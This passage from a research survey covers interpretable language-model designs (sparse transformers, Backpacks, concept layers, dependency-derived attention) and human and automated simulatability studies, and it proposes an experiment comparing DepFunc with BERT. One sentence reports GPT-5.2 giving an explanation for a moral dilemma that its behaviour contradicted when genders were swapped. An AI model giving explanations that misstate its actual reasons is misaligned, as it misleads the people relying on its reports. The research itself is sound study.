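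The objection barely applies to Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit. Most of their tests change the network's neurons and head directly, without a map, and they used a linear map to find the single direction inside the head. It also doesn't apply to the wiring of DepFunc, because Gamallo decided what the "object" step would do before the program had read any text. It would apply to DepFunc's vectors if someone trained a complicated model to explain what they mean.

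## Transformers designed to be easier to read

Researchers can constrain a transformer's design so that some parts are readable from the start, rather than train an ordinary one and work out its circuits afterwards. They have done this without giving the model a syntax tree, by removing most of the connections, by building predictions from fixed vectors, by adding a layer of named concepts, and by deriving attention from a model of dependency links.

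### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has connections to nearly every number in the running vector, so circuits are hard to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models learned to predict Python code, which offers simple tasks with clear answers, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

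To measure readability, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 such tasks:

1. A program searches for the fewest nodes (neurons and other single numbers inside the model) that can do the task by themselves. It fixes every other node at its average value.
2. The circuit passes if its average loss is at most 0.15, which roughly means giving the right token a probability of 86%.
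3. The researchers count the circuit's edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.
4. They take the geometric mean over the tasks, so that one huge circuit doesn't dominate. For circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges it is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 505.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on them.

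The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. This explains how the head finds the right token, which Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit did not, although finding a quotation mark is much easier than finding a subject.

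Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made those mistakes, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the prediction could have failed.

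The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. The circuits also do not meet a stricter standard of faithfulness, under which a researcher should be able to swap any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent. A small circuit may still have many connections to the rest of the model. The six main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, while the main parts of the string circuit have 41, of which the task uses 9.

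*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Counting only nonzero weights matters because zeros need no explanation. If zeros were included, a model with 999 of them in every 1,000 weights would count as 99.9% explained before anyone had examined it.

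Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, partly because graphics processors multiply whole blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A sparse model used this way is a post-hoc explanation of the ordinary one, so someone has to check its faithfulness on each task.

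### Predictions from fixed sense vectors

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, left the transformer's weights alone and restricted its output. A Backpack model gives every word 16 "sense vectors", which are the same in every sentence. An ordinary transformer reads the text, but all it can do is decide how much of each sense vector to use:

*oᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ₗ αₗᵢⱼ C*(*xⱼ*)*ₗ*

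Here *C*(*xⱼ*)*ₗ* is sense *l* of word *j*, and the weight *αₗᵢⱼ* is never negative. A linear step turns *oᵢ* into a score for each possible next word. Each sense vector therefore raises the scores of the same words wherever it occurs, and the context only changes how strong its effect is.

The Backpack's senses differ from dictionary senses. For many verbs, sense 14 promotes likely objects. Its top words for *build* include *bridges*, *wall* and *rapport*. These resemble the selectional preferences that DepFunc counts from parsed text, although the Backpack was trained without labels for grammatical objects.

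Suppose the text so far is "engineers build", and consider only two senses per word, with invented numbers:

| Word | Sense | Weight | Score for *bridges* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *engineers* | Topic | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| *build* | Topic | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| *engineers* | Objects | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0 |
| *build* | Objects | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Sum | | | | 5.7 |

A reader can trace 4.0 of the 5.7 to the objects of *build*, much as they can trace the 36 in DepFunc's vector for *catch* to particular verbs. But DepFunc's class is a list of words that the reader can look up in the corpus, whereas a sense vector is learned, and its top five words reveal little about its effect on the other 50,000 or so in the vocabulary. DepFunc also combines words according to the tree, while the 0.8 comes from a transformer with up to 124 million parameters, and the sum doesn't show why it is 0.8.

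Hewitt and colleagues tested the senses by editing them. Sense 10 of many profession nouns carries a gender stereotype. To measure the bias, they used openings such as "My CEO said that" and divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, *he* or *she*, by the probability of the other. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias.

| Model | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, gender direction removed from the noun | 7.02 | 6.72 |
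| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 4.34 | 2.88 |
| Backpack, sense 10 reduced by the best amount for each noun | 4.34 | 2.16 |

The edits did what the reading of sense 10 predicted, but some of the bias must come from elsewhere in the model.

The largest Backpack, with 170 million parameters, predicts text as well as a transformer with 124 million (perplexity 20.1 against 20.2). At equal size, the Backpack seems to be slightly worse. A Backpack with 100 million parameters had a perplexity of 23.5, while a transformer of that size would probably have scored about 22, since transformers with 70 and 124 million scored 24.5 and 20.2. The Backpack is clearly worse at grammar, with the largest one scoring 76.3 on BLiMP against 81.9 for the 124-million-parameter transformer.

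Hewitt and colleagues believe no architecture is inherently interpretable, so they do not describe Backpacks that way. They think the design offers a guarantee about how senses affect predictions, and that its usefulness depends on what the senses turn out to contain.

### A layer of named concepts

The concepts in a concept layer are named before training, whereas people have to work out afterwards what each sense in a Backpack does. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) trained individual neurons to represent concepts that people can understand, and used them both to classify text and to generate it. The company Guide Labs has since built a much larger model with 8 billion parameters, announced in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026).

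Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain the design. A transformer produces a vector *h* for each position, and the concept layer splits it into three parts:

*h* = Σ*ᵢ kᵢKᵢ* + Σ*ⱼ uⱼUⱼ* + *ε*

The first sum covers 33,732 named concepts, where *Kᵢ* is a concept's vector and *kᵢ* is how strongly the model activates it. The second covers a larger number of unnamed concepts, and *ε* is the remainder. The final step is linear, as in a Backpack, so the score for any next word is also the exact sum of three parts.

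That exactness is weaker evidence than it sounds, because *ε* is defined as the remainder and the parts would add up exactly even if the concept vectors were random. The share of the score that comes from the named concepts matters more. Training pushes the model away from relying on *ε* by randomly switching it off. Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each score that doesn't come from *ε*, but they count named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contribute 2.0 to a score, the unnamed ones 1.5 and the remainder 0.5, the share is 87.5%. It is still 87.5% if the named concepts contribute 0.1 and the unnamed ones 3.4, although a reader could then explain almost none of the score.

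People can try to name the unnamed concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports such concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word *you* in six languages. These names are post-hoc explanations and need testing like any others.

To produce the original names, a language model tagged millions of passages, a program grouped the tags, and a language model named the groups. To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people lists of words typical of the passages for a concept. People recognised a concept in the list in 55% of responses and found the list incoherent in 17%. For 34 concepts, people then rated how well various names fitted the words, on a scale from 1 to 5. The machine-made names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72. So the names suit the passages,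 but the study did not test whether they match Steerling's internal variables.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The formula partly addresses this, because each concept adds a known amount to the score, and changing that amount while holding the other parts fixed changes the output. But most of the transformer's computation happens before the concept layer, and the concept names may not describe it. A concept can also carry information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender, and say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

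Subtracting a concept's vector to remove the concept can also affect unrelated words. Subtracting the vector for academic and commercial publishing made publishing words less likely, but it also made words such as *problem* and *breakpoints* more likely. Madsen and colleagues had to add a rule that lets the subtraction lower words' scores but never raise them.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) also requires the named concepts to be a sufficient summary of what determines the output. Steerling doesn't meet this requirement, because its unnamed concepts and remainder can change the output while every named concept stays the same.

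Steerling's training also helps researchers find out which input words mattered. Like BERT, it learns by filling in hidden words, so it has a learned representation of a missing word. Researchers can compare each input word with that representation instead of deleting the word, which would give the model a kind of text absent from its training. Madsen and colleagues do this by adding up the model's sensitivity along a path from the "missing" representation to that of the actual word. The training, as described, includes both ends of that path but not the blends in between.

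The concept layer adds only 4% to the parameters, going by its share of the total. Steerling trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Those models differ from it in many ways, so the gap doesn't show how much the concept layer reduces performance. Better evidence comes from smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing. They report a small reduction in performance that did not grow with scale.

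### Dependency links that turn into attention

*Probabilistic Transformer* (Wu and Tu, 2023) starts from dependency grammar and arrives at a computation very close to attention. For each word, the model infers the word's head and a hidden label, which stands for the word's grammatical role and perhaps its meaning. A table *S* scores how well each label suits each word, and a table *T* scores how well the labels of a word and its head go together. The model starts with a guess about the labels, uses it to estimate the heads, uses the heads to improve the labels, and repeats.

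Suppose there are two labels, "thing" and "action". *Federer* and *Nadal* are things with probability 0.9, and *beat* is an action with probability 0.9. *T* gives 2 to a link between a thing and an action and 0 to any other link. The expected scores for linking *Federer* to the other words are

- to *beat*: 2 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 1.64
- to *Nadal*: 2 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.36

The exponential formula that produces attention weights turns these scores into probabilities of 0.78 for *beat* and 0.22 for *Nadal*.

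To save parameters, Wu and Tu write *T* as the product of two smaller tables, *U* and *V*. Multiplying the label probabilities by *U* gives the equivalent of a transformer's query, and multiplying them by *V* gives the equivalent of a key. In the example, the query for *Federer* could be (0.9, 0.1) and the key for *beat* (1.8, 0.2), which again give a score of 1.64. In the table, "softmax" means the exponential formula.

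| Step | Dependency model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Current state of word *i* | *zᵢ*, its label probabilities | *hᵢ*, its vector |
| Query | *qᵢ* = *zᵢU* | *qᵢ* = *hᵢW*(query) |
| Key | *kⱼ* = *zⱼV* | *kⱼ* = *hⱼW*(key) |
| Value | *vⱼ* = *zⱼV* | *vⱼ* = *hⱼW*(value) |
| Weights | *αᵢⱼ* = softmax(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / λ) | *αᵢⱼ* = softmax(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) |
| Weighted sum | *oᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ* | *oᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ* |
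| New state | softmax(*Sᵢ* + 2 Σ *oᵢUᵀ*) | *hᵢ* + Σ *oᵢW*(output), then a feed-forward network |

The constants λ and √*d* only scale the scores. The sums in the last row run over parallel sets of links in the dependency model and over attention heads in the transformer. The dependency model uses *V* for both keys and values, reuses the same tables in every round, has no feed-forward network and never links a word to itself.

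The close match depends on assuming that a link scores the same whichever word is the head. In the example, *beat* therefore needs a partner too, and *Federer* and *Nadal* each get a probability of 0.5. In a proper tree, *beat* would be the root. Wu and Tu can add a root, but nothing in their model forces the links to form a tree. The links also have no labels such as "subject". The basic model ignores word order, so the version in the experiments scores links differently depending on the distance between words.

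Even so, the result makes the contrast between syntax and attention less sharp. When a dependency model is unsure which link is right, it computes a weighted sum over the other words, as attention does. If one link had a probability of 1, the sum would draw on that word alone, as if the model were following a parser's choice. DepFunc differs from a transformer mainly in the kind of links it uses, which have labels, come from a parser and are treated as certain.

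The design does not make the learned links easy to read. Each weight is defined as the probability of a link, but Wu and Tu found that the links their trained models inferred only partly matched human intuition. The hidden labels have no names. Wu and Tu also warn against using the parallel to interpret ordinary transformers, whose performance can fall if their keys and values have to share one table.

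On small datasets the model performed about as well as the transformer, often with a fifth to a half as many parameters. It scored 75.5 to the transformer's 74.0 at finding names in text, and 84.6 to 82.1 on a test of new grammatical combinations. It was worse at predicting hidden words, with perplexities of 62.9 and 123.2 on two collections of text, compared with the transformer's 58.4 and 101.9. With more than 100,000 training sentences it did much worse than the transformer, possibly because it lacks a feed-forward network.

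### What readability costs

These are the largest scales the studies report:

| Design | Scale | Compared with ordinary transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Needs 100 to 1,000 times the computing for similar ability |
| Backpack | 170 million parameters | Predicts text as well as a model with 124 million, but is 5.6 points worse on BLiMP |
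| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times the computing |
| Probabilistic Transformer | About 60,000 training sentences | Similar on several small tasks, well behind on larger data |

Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models, and report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones. Steerling's small penalty fits that view, but the sparse models so far do not. This may be because the designs constrain different amounts of the model. Sparsity applies to nearly every weight, so a reader can follow a whole computation from input to output, but the penalty is large. Backpacks and Steerling constrain only the last step, and their penalty is far smaller because an ordinary transformer still does the earlier computation. A reader can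 see which senses or concepts raised a word's score, but has to use probes and circuits to find out why the transformer selected them.

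## Testing which model people understand better

Researchers can count a circuit's edges or measure a concept's share of a score without asking anyone to use the model. These figures matter to users only if they help people do something, such as predict the model's next answer or notice a mistake. Experiments with people test this directly, and several have compared a simple model with a complex one. Two searches of preprints found no experiment that gave people the same test on a syntax-structured model and a transformer, although one may exist in journals or proceedings that the searches didn't cover.

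### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of interpretability by how close they come to real use:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People doing the real job | Doctors diagnose patients with a model's help |
| Human-grounded | Usually laypeople, on a simplified task | People predict what a model will answer |
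| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program measures how sparse a model is |

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded tests most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that a type of model is readable. Researchers can then work on making it more accurate. Gamallo's comparison of DepFunc with BERT is a test of this kind, but nobody had first done the experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim say researchers commonly take this shortcut, declaring a class of models interpretable because "you'll know it when you see it".

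Most of the experiments below are human-grounded and use one of two tasks. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim count word intrusion as a form of this task. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's answer, then predict the model's answer to an edited version of the input. Researchers call success at either task simulatability, a looser use of the word than Lipton's because people can predict the output by any means.

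Someone who relies on a model also has to find its faults and decide when to trust it. Researchers can test fault-finding by planting a fault and seeing who notices. Marks and colleagues planted one when they trained a classifier to confuse gender with profession. Application-grounded tests would be the best evidence, but they take a lot of time, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that language researchers rarely run them.

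### A clear formula and a bad prediction

The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), ran four experiments in which 3,800 people worked with models that estimated apartment prices, not language models. One model used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and the other used eight. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

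In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments. Those given a model then guessed what it would predict for twelve more. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed best, while people who could see the eight-feature formula guessed worst, even compared with those who saw no formula.

After each guess, participants saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. For ordinary apartments, copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate on average. But participants with the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box.

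One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the formula could have spotted this, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see it. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they met the model. This let the researchers measure the weight of advice, or how far people moved towards the model:

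weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ reliably between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. In this experiment, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the bad predictions. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they were worse again, unless a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment.

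If so, DepFunc could have the same problem, because its tree, word classes and vectors contain far more than eight numbers. A user busy with them might overlook an odd sentence or a bad parse. Transparency hindered people who were trying to price an apartment, but it helped the researchers, who were looking for a fault and had time to find one. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms.

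### Predicting models that read text

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict the answers of two neural networks, one that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicts income from a table of personal data. The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave 2,166 responses. Each student predicted a network's answers, saw explanations, and then predicted the same answers again.

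The network was right on about 81% of reviews. On an ordinary sample, a student who knew nothing about the network could therefore predict its answers about 81% of the time by giving the true sentiment of each review. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing reviews so that the network was wrong on half of them, which lowers that strategy's score to 50%.

Students' accuracy on the reviews started at about 63%. The five kinds of explanation changed it by −1.9 to +3.8 points, with margins of error of 9 to 13 points, so none clearly helped. With both tasks combined, the only clear improvement was on the income data, where LIME added 11 points. LIME approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a simple weighted sum.

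One of the five explanations came from a network with built-in explanations. It classifies a sentence by finding the most similar stored example, which it shows to the user. It was almost as accurate as the ordinary network (80.6% against 80.9%), and its explanations improved predictions about edited inputs by 9.5 points across both kinds of data. The improvement is encouraging for built-in explanations, but it was the only significant result among ten comparisons. Ten independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time.

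Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer, but their ratings did not predict whether they would get the next question right. This weakens the evidence from *B-cos LM* (2025), in which five annotators rated the explanations from a redesigned transformer above those from three post-hoc methods for BERT, but did not have to predict anything.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the missing comparison. (This is not the Arora who studied neuron circuits.) It compares BERT with a linear model that has one weight per word and ignores word order. Both models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, BERT with 89.8% accuracy and the linear model with 87.8%. People get only about 60% right, so they can't predict the models' answers well just by judging the reviews themselves.

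The study had 173 participants, about 25 per group. During practice, they guessed a model's answer for a review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence, which updated on the screen as they edited. Most groups also saw highlighted words. The test was the same but without the highlights. The first column below covers practice and test together, because people always guessed before seeing an explanation. The other two columns cover only the test.

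| Model and help during practice | Guesses correct (%) | Answers reversed by editing (%) | Confidence removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no help | 53.1 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own word weights | 54.5 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| BERT, no help | 57.1 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| BERT, word weights from a linear imitation | 60.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
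| BERT, the same plus 40 telltale words | 55.7 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

Integrated gradients is another way of scoring how much each word matters. Even after seeing the linear model's exact weights, people guessed its answers no better than BERT's, and no explanation reliably improved their guesses. This is evidence against the idea that a transparent design is enough to help people understand a model. But people had to rely on what they remembered from 20 practice reviews, and they might have done better if they could see the weights while guessing.

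Editing showed clearer differences. People learned most from a list of 40 words from a second linear model, which Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. The imitation agreed with BERT on only 88.2% of reviews, so Rudin's objection to imitations applies, but the list still helped. This doesn't show that BERT is easier to understand than the original linear model, because nobody gave that model's readers a similar list.

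Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked 480 people to spot fakes among the same kind of reviews, with the words important to a model highlighted. Highlights from a linear model helped most, followed by LIME highlights for BERT and then BERT's attention weights. The attention highlights were at a disadvantage because they didn't show whether a word pointed to a fake or a genuine review. In an earlier experiment by Lai and colleagues, highlights without that information did not reliably help even when they came from the linear model. The 2020 study also measured how well people did the task, which Jacovi and Goldberg do not accept as proof that an explanation is faithful.

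Neither linear model can distinguish "Federer beat Nadal" from "Nadal beat Federer". These studies therefore provide evidence about simple and complex models, but little about whether grammar helps people understand a model.

### Language models in place of people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have a language model make the predictions instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) uses this method to estimate how useful explanations would be to people.

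Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to the explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. The study reports the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

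gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it intervened.

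Other results are less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models' ordinary explanations gave five predictors no advantage. Training the models to explain themselves produced explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but that there was much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

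A language model may also do well on such a test without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave predictors only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. The predictors still agreed with the model under study more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The model had got half of the items wrong, so a predictor that always chose the right answer would have agreed with it only 50% of the time. To reach 70%, a predictor had to match at least 40% of the model's mistakes. The predictors probably matched these mistakes because the same items were confusing for both.

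In that study, one explanation associated dentists with words such as *Dentistry* and *teeth*, while another listed *Scholarship* and *Professor* as evidence that a person was not a dentist. The predictor scored 0.712 with either explanation. Replacing the answer names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" caused a different problem, because the best explanation then just revealed which class was which. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models might use explanations better.

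In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people answer 700 questions about how GPT-4 would respond to a follow-up question. Seeing GPT-4's explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers. Two language models doing a similar task, with explanations from three models, gained 15 to 31 points on average. They could decline to answer, so part of that gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people had answered, a language model gave the same yes-or-no prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, so it would be a poor substitute for human readers in a comparison of DepFunc and BERT.

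### The missing experiment

A fair test would give both models the same task and the same sentences. For example, each model could choose whether "Federer beat Nadal" or "Nadal beat Federer" is closer in meaning to "Federer defeated Nadal". DepFunc can process these sentences, and because the model only has to choose the closer of two, it doesn't matter that BERT gives nearly every pair a high similarity score. Other items could depend on the sense of a verb.

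The two models should be trained on the same text and be about equally accurate. One way to match their accuracy is to train transformers of several sizes and use the smallest that is as accurate as DepFunc. Half of the items should be ones that the model gets wrong. The test should also include a set of items on which the two models give the same answers, so that readers' knowledge of English helps them equally with both.

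Each reader would do four tasks:

| Task | What the reader does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Says which sentence the model will choose | Share of correct predictions |
| Predict after an edit | Sees the model's answer, then predicts it again after a word or the word order changes | Share of correct predictions |
| Find a fault | Decides whether this copy of the model has a fault, then picks out new sentences it will get wrong | Faults found, false alarms and correct picks |
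| Decide when to trust | Answers first, sees the model's answer, then keeps or changes their own | Right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected |

The planted faults have to work in both models. One fault could come from the training text, where hundreds of added recipes might make *beat* a cooking verb. Another could reverse who did what in sentences with certain verbs. In DepFunc, the researchers would swap the parser's labels in sentences with those verbs. They would continue training the transformer on reversed examples until it made the same mistakes on the same sentences. Some copies of the models should have no fault, because otherwise a reader who always reports a fault would get a perfect score.

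For DepFunc, readers would see the tree, the words in each class and the strongest contexts in each vector. For the transformer, they would see attention maps and labelled features or circuits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that explanations pointing to whole sentences helped prediction more than those pointing to single words, so a pilot study should find the best presentation for each model. All readers would get the same amount of time. They could edit sentences and rerun their model during practice but not during the test, because running the model would be the quickest way to predict its output.

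Half of the readers should have linguistic training. For each model, some readers should see only inputs and outputs as a control, because one model may be easier to predict even without any view of its internals. In the hotel study, guesses about BERT were slightly better than guesses about the linear model before anyone saw an explanation.

The number of readers depends on how large a difference the experiment should detect. Suppose readers predict one model correctly 75% of the time (*p*₁) and the other 60% of the time (*p*₂), with an average of 67.5% (*p*). The number of independent judgements needed per group is

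*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 152

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

One person's answers are not independent, since some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes 20 predictions and the correlation between their answers is 0.05, the experiment needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many judgements as it would with independent answers. That is about 297 judgements per group, or 15 people. With a correlation of 0.2, it needs 37 people per group. If each person gives only one verdict on whether a model has a fault, that part of the experiment needs 152 people per group.

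Comparing how much readers gain from seeing inside each model takes more data, because each gain is a difference between two groups. If readers who can't see inside get 60% right for both models, the experiment needs about 320 independent judgements per group. Testing both models with two kinds of reader, with and without the inside view, takes about 250 people at the lower correlation. The analysis should also allow for some sentences being harder than others.

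The real difference may be much smaller than 15 points. Explanations changed accuracy by less than 4 points in Hase and Bansal's text experiment and by 2 points in Hong and Roth's. Distinguishing 65% accuracy from 60% takes about 1,470 independent judgements per group, so a null result from a small experiment would be weak evidence of no difference.

### What would spoil the comparison

Readers might usually be able to predict a model's answer from the words alone, without considering how they combine. They could then ignore the tree and the attention maps, and the two models would look equally clear. A simple check is to run a model that ignores word order and remove most of the items on which it gives the same answer as the model being tested. The test sentences should also differ in kind from the practice ones. *ALMANACS* (2023), a set of tests for explanations, does this because people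 or programs can otherwise predict a model's answers by analogy with examples they have seen.

Linguists may trust labels such as "subject" because they know what the labels ought to mean. Their training would then help them unless the labels are inaccurate, in which case it could mislead them. To measure this effect, the test should include some copies of the structured model with correct trees but a composition step that ignores the labels. Readers can detect this fault by checking the vectors, but not from the tree. Readers studying the transformer need a similarly misleading component, such as an attention head that tracks objects but barely affects the output. Some readers should also have experience with neural networks, since linguistic training is little help in reading a circuit.

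Comparing a small DepFunc with the large BERT would not show whether size or structure made one easier to predict. Size could matter because, in the apartment study, the clear model was easiest to predict with two features and hardest with eight, so transparency had opposite effects depending on size. The experiment should include a small and a large version of each design if both designs can reach the same accuracy. If only the small tree model is easy to predict, a tree model large enough to be useful may not be readable.

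Explanations can also persuade without being faithful. Hong and Roth describe a participant in their study who read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and was misled by this plausible detail into predicting that it would call police work dangerous. The experiment should therefore record confidence separately from accuracy, and give some readers explanations taken from a different sentence or a differently trained copy of the model. If those readers become just as confident as the others but predict worse, confidence doesn't indicate whether an explanation is faithful. If they also predict just as well, the genuine explanations weren't helping.
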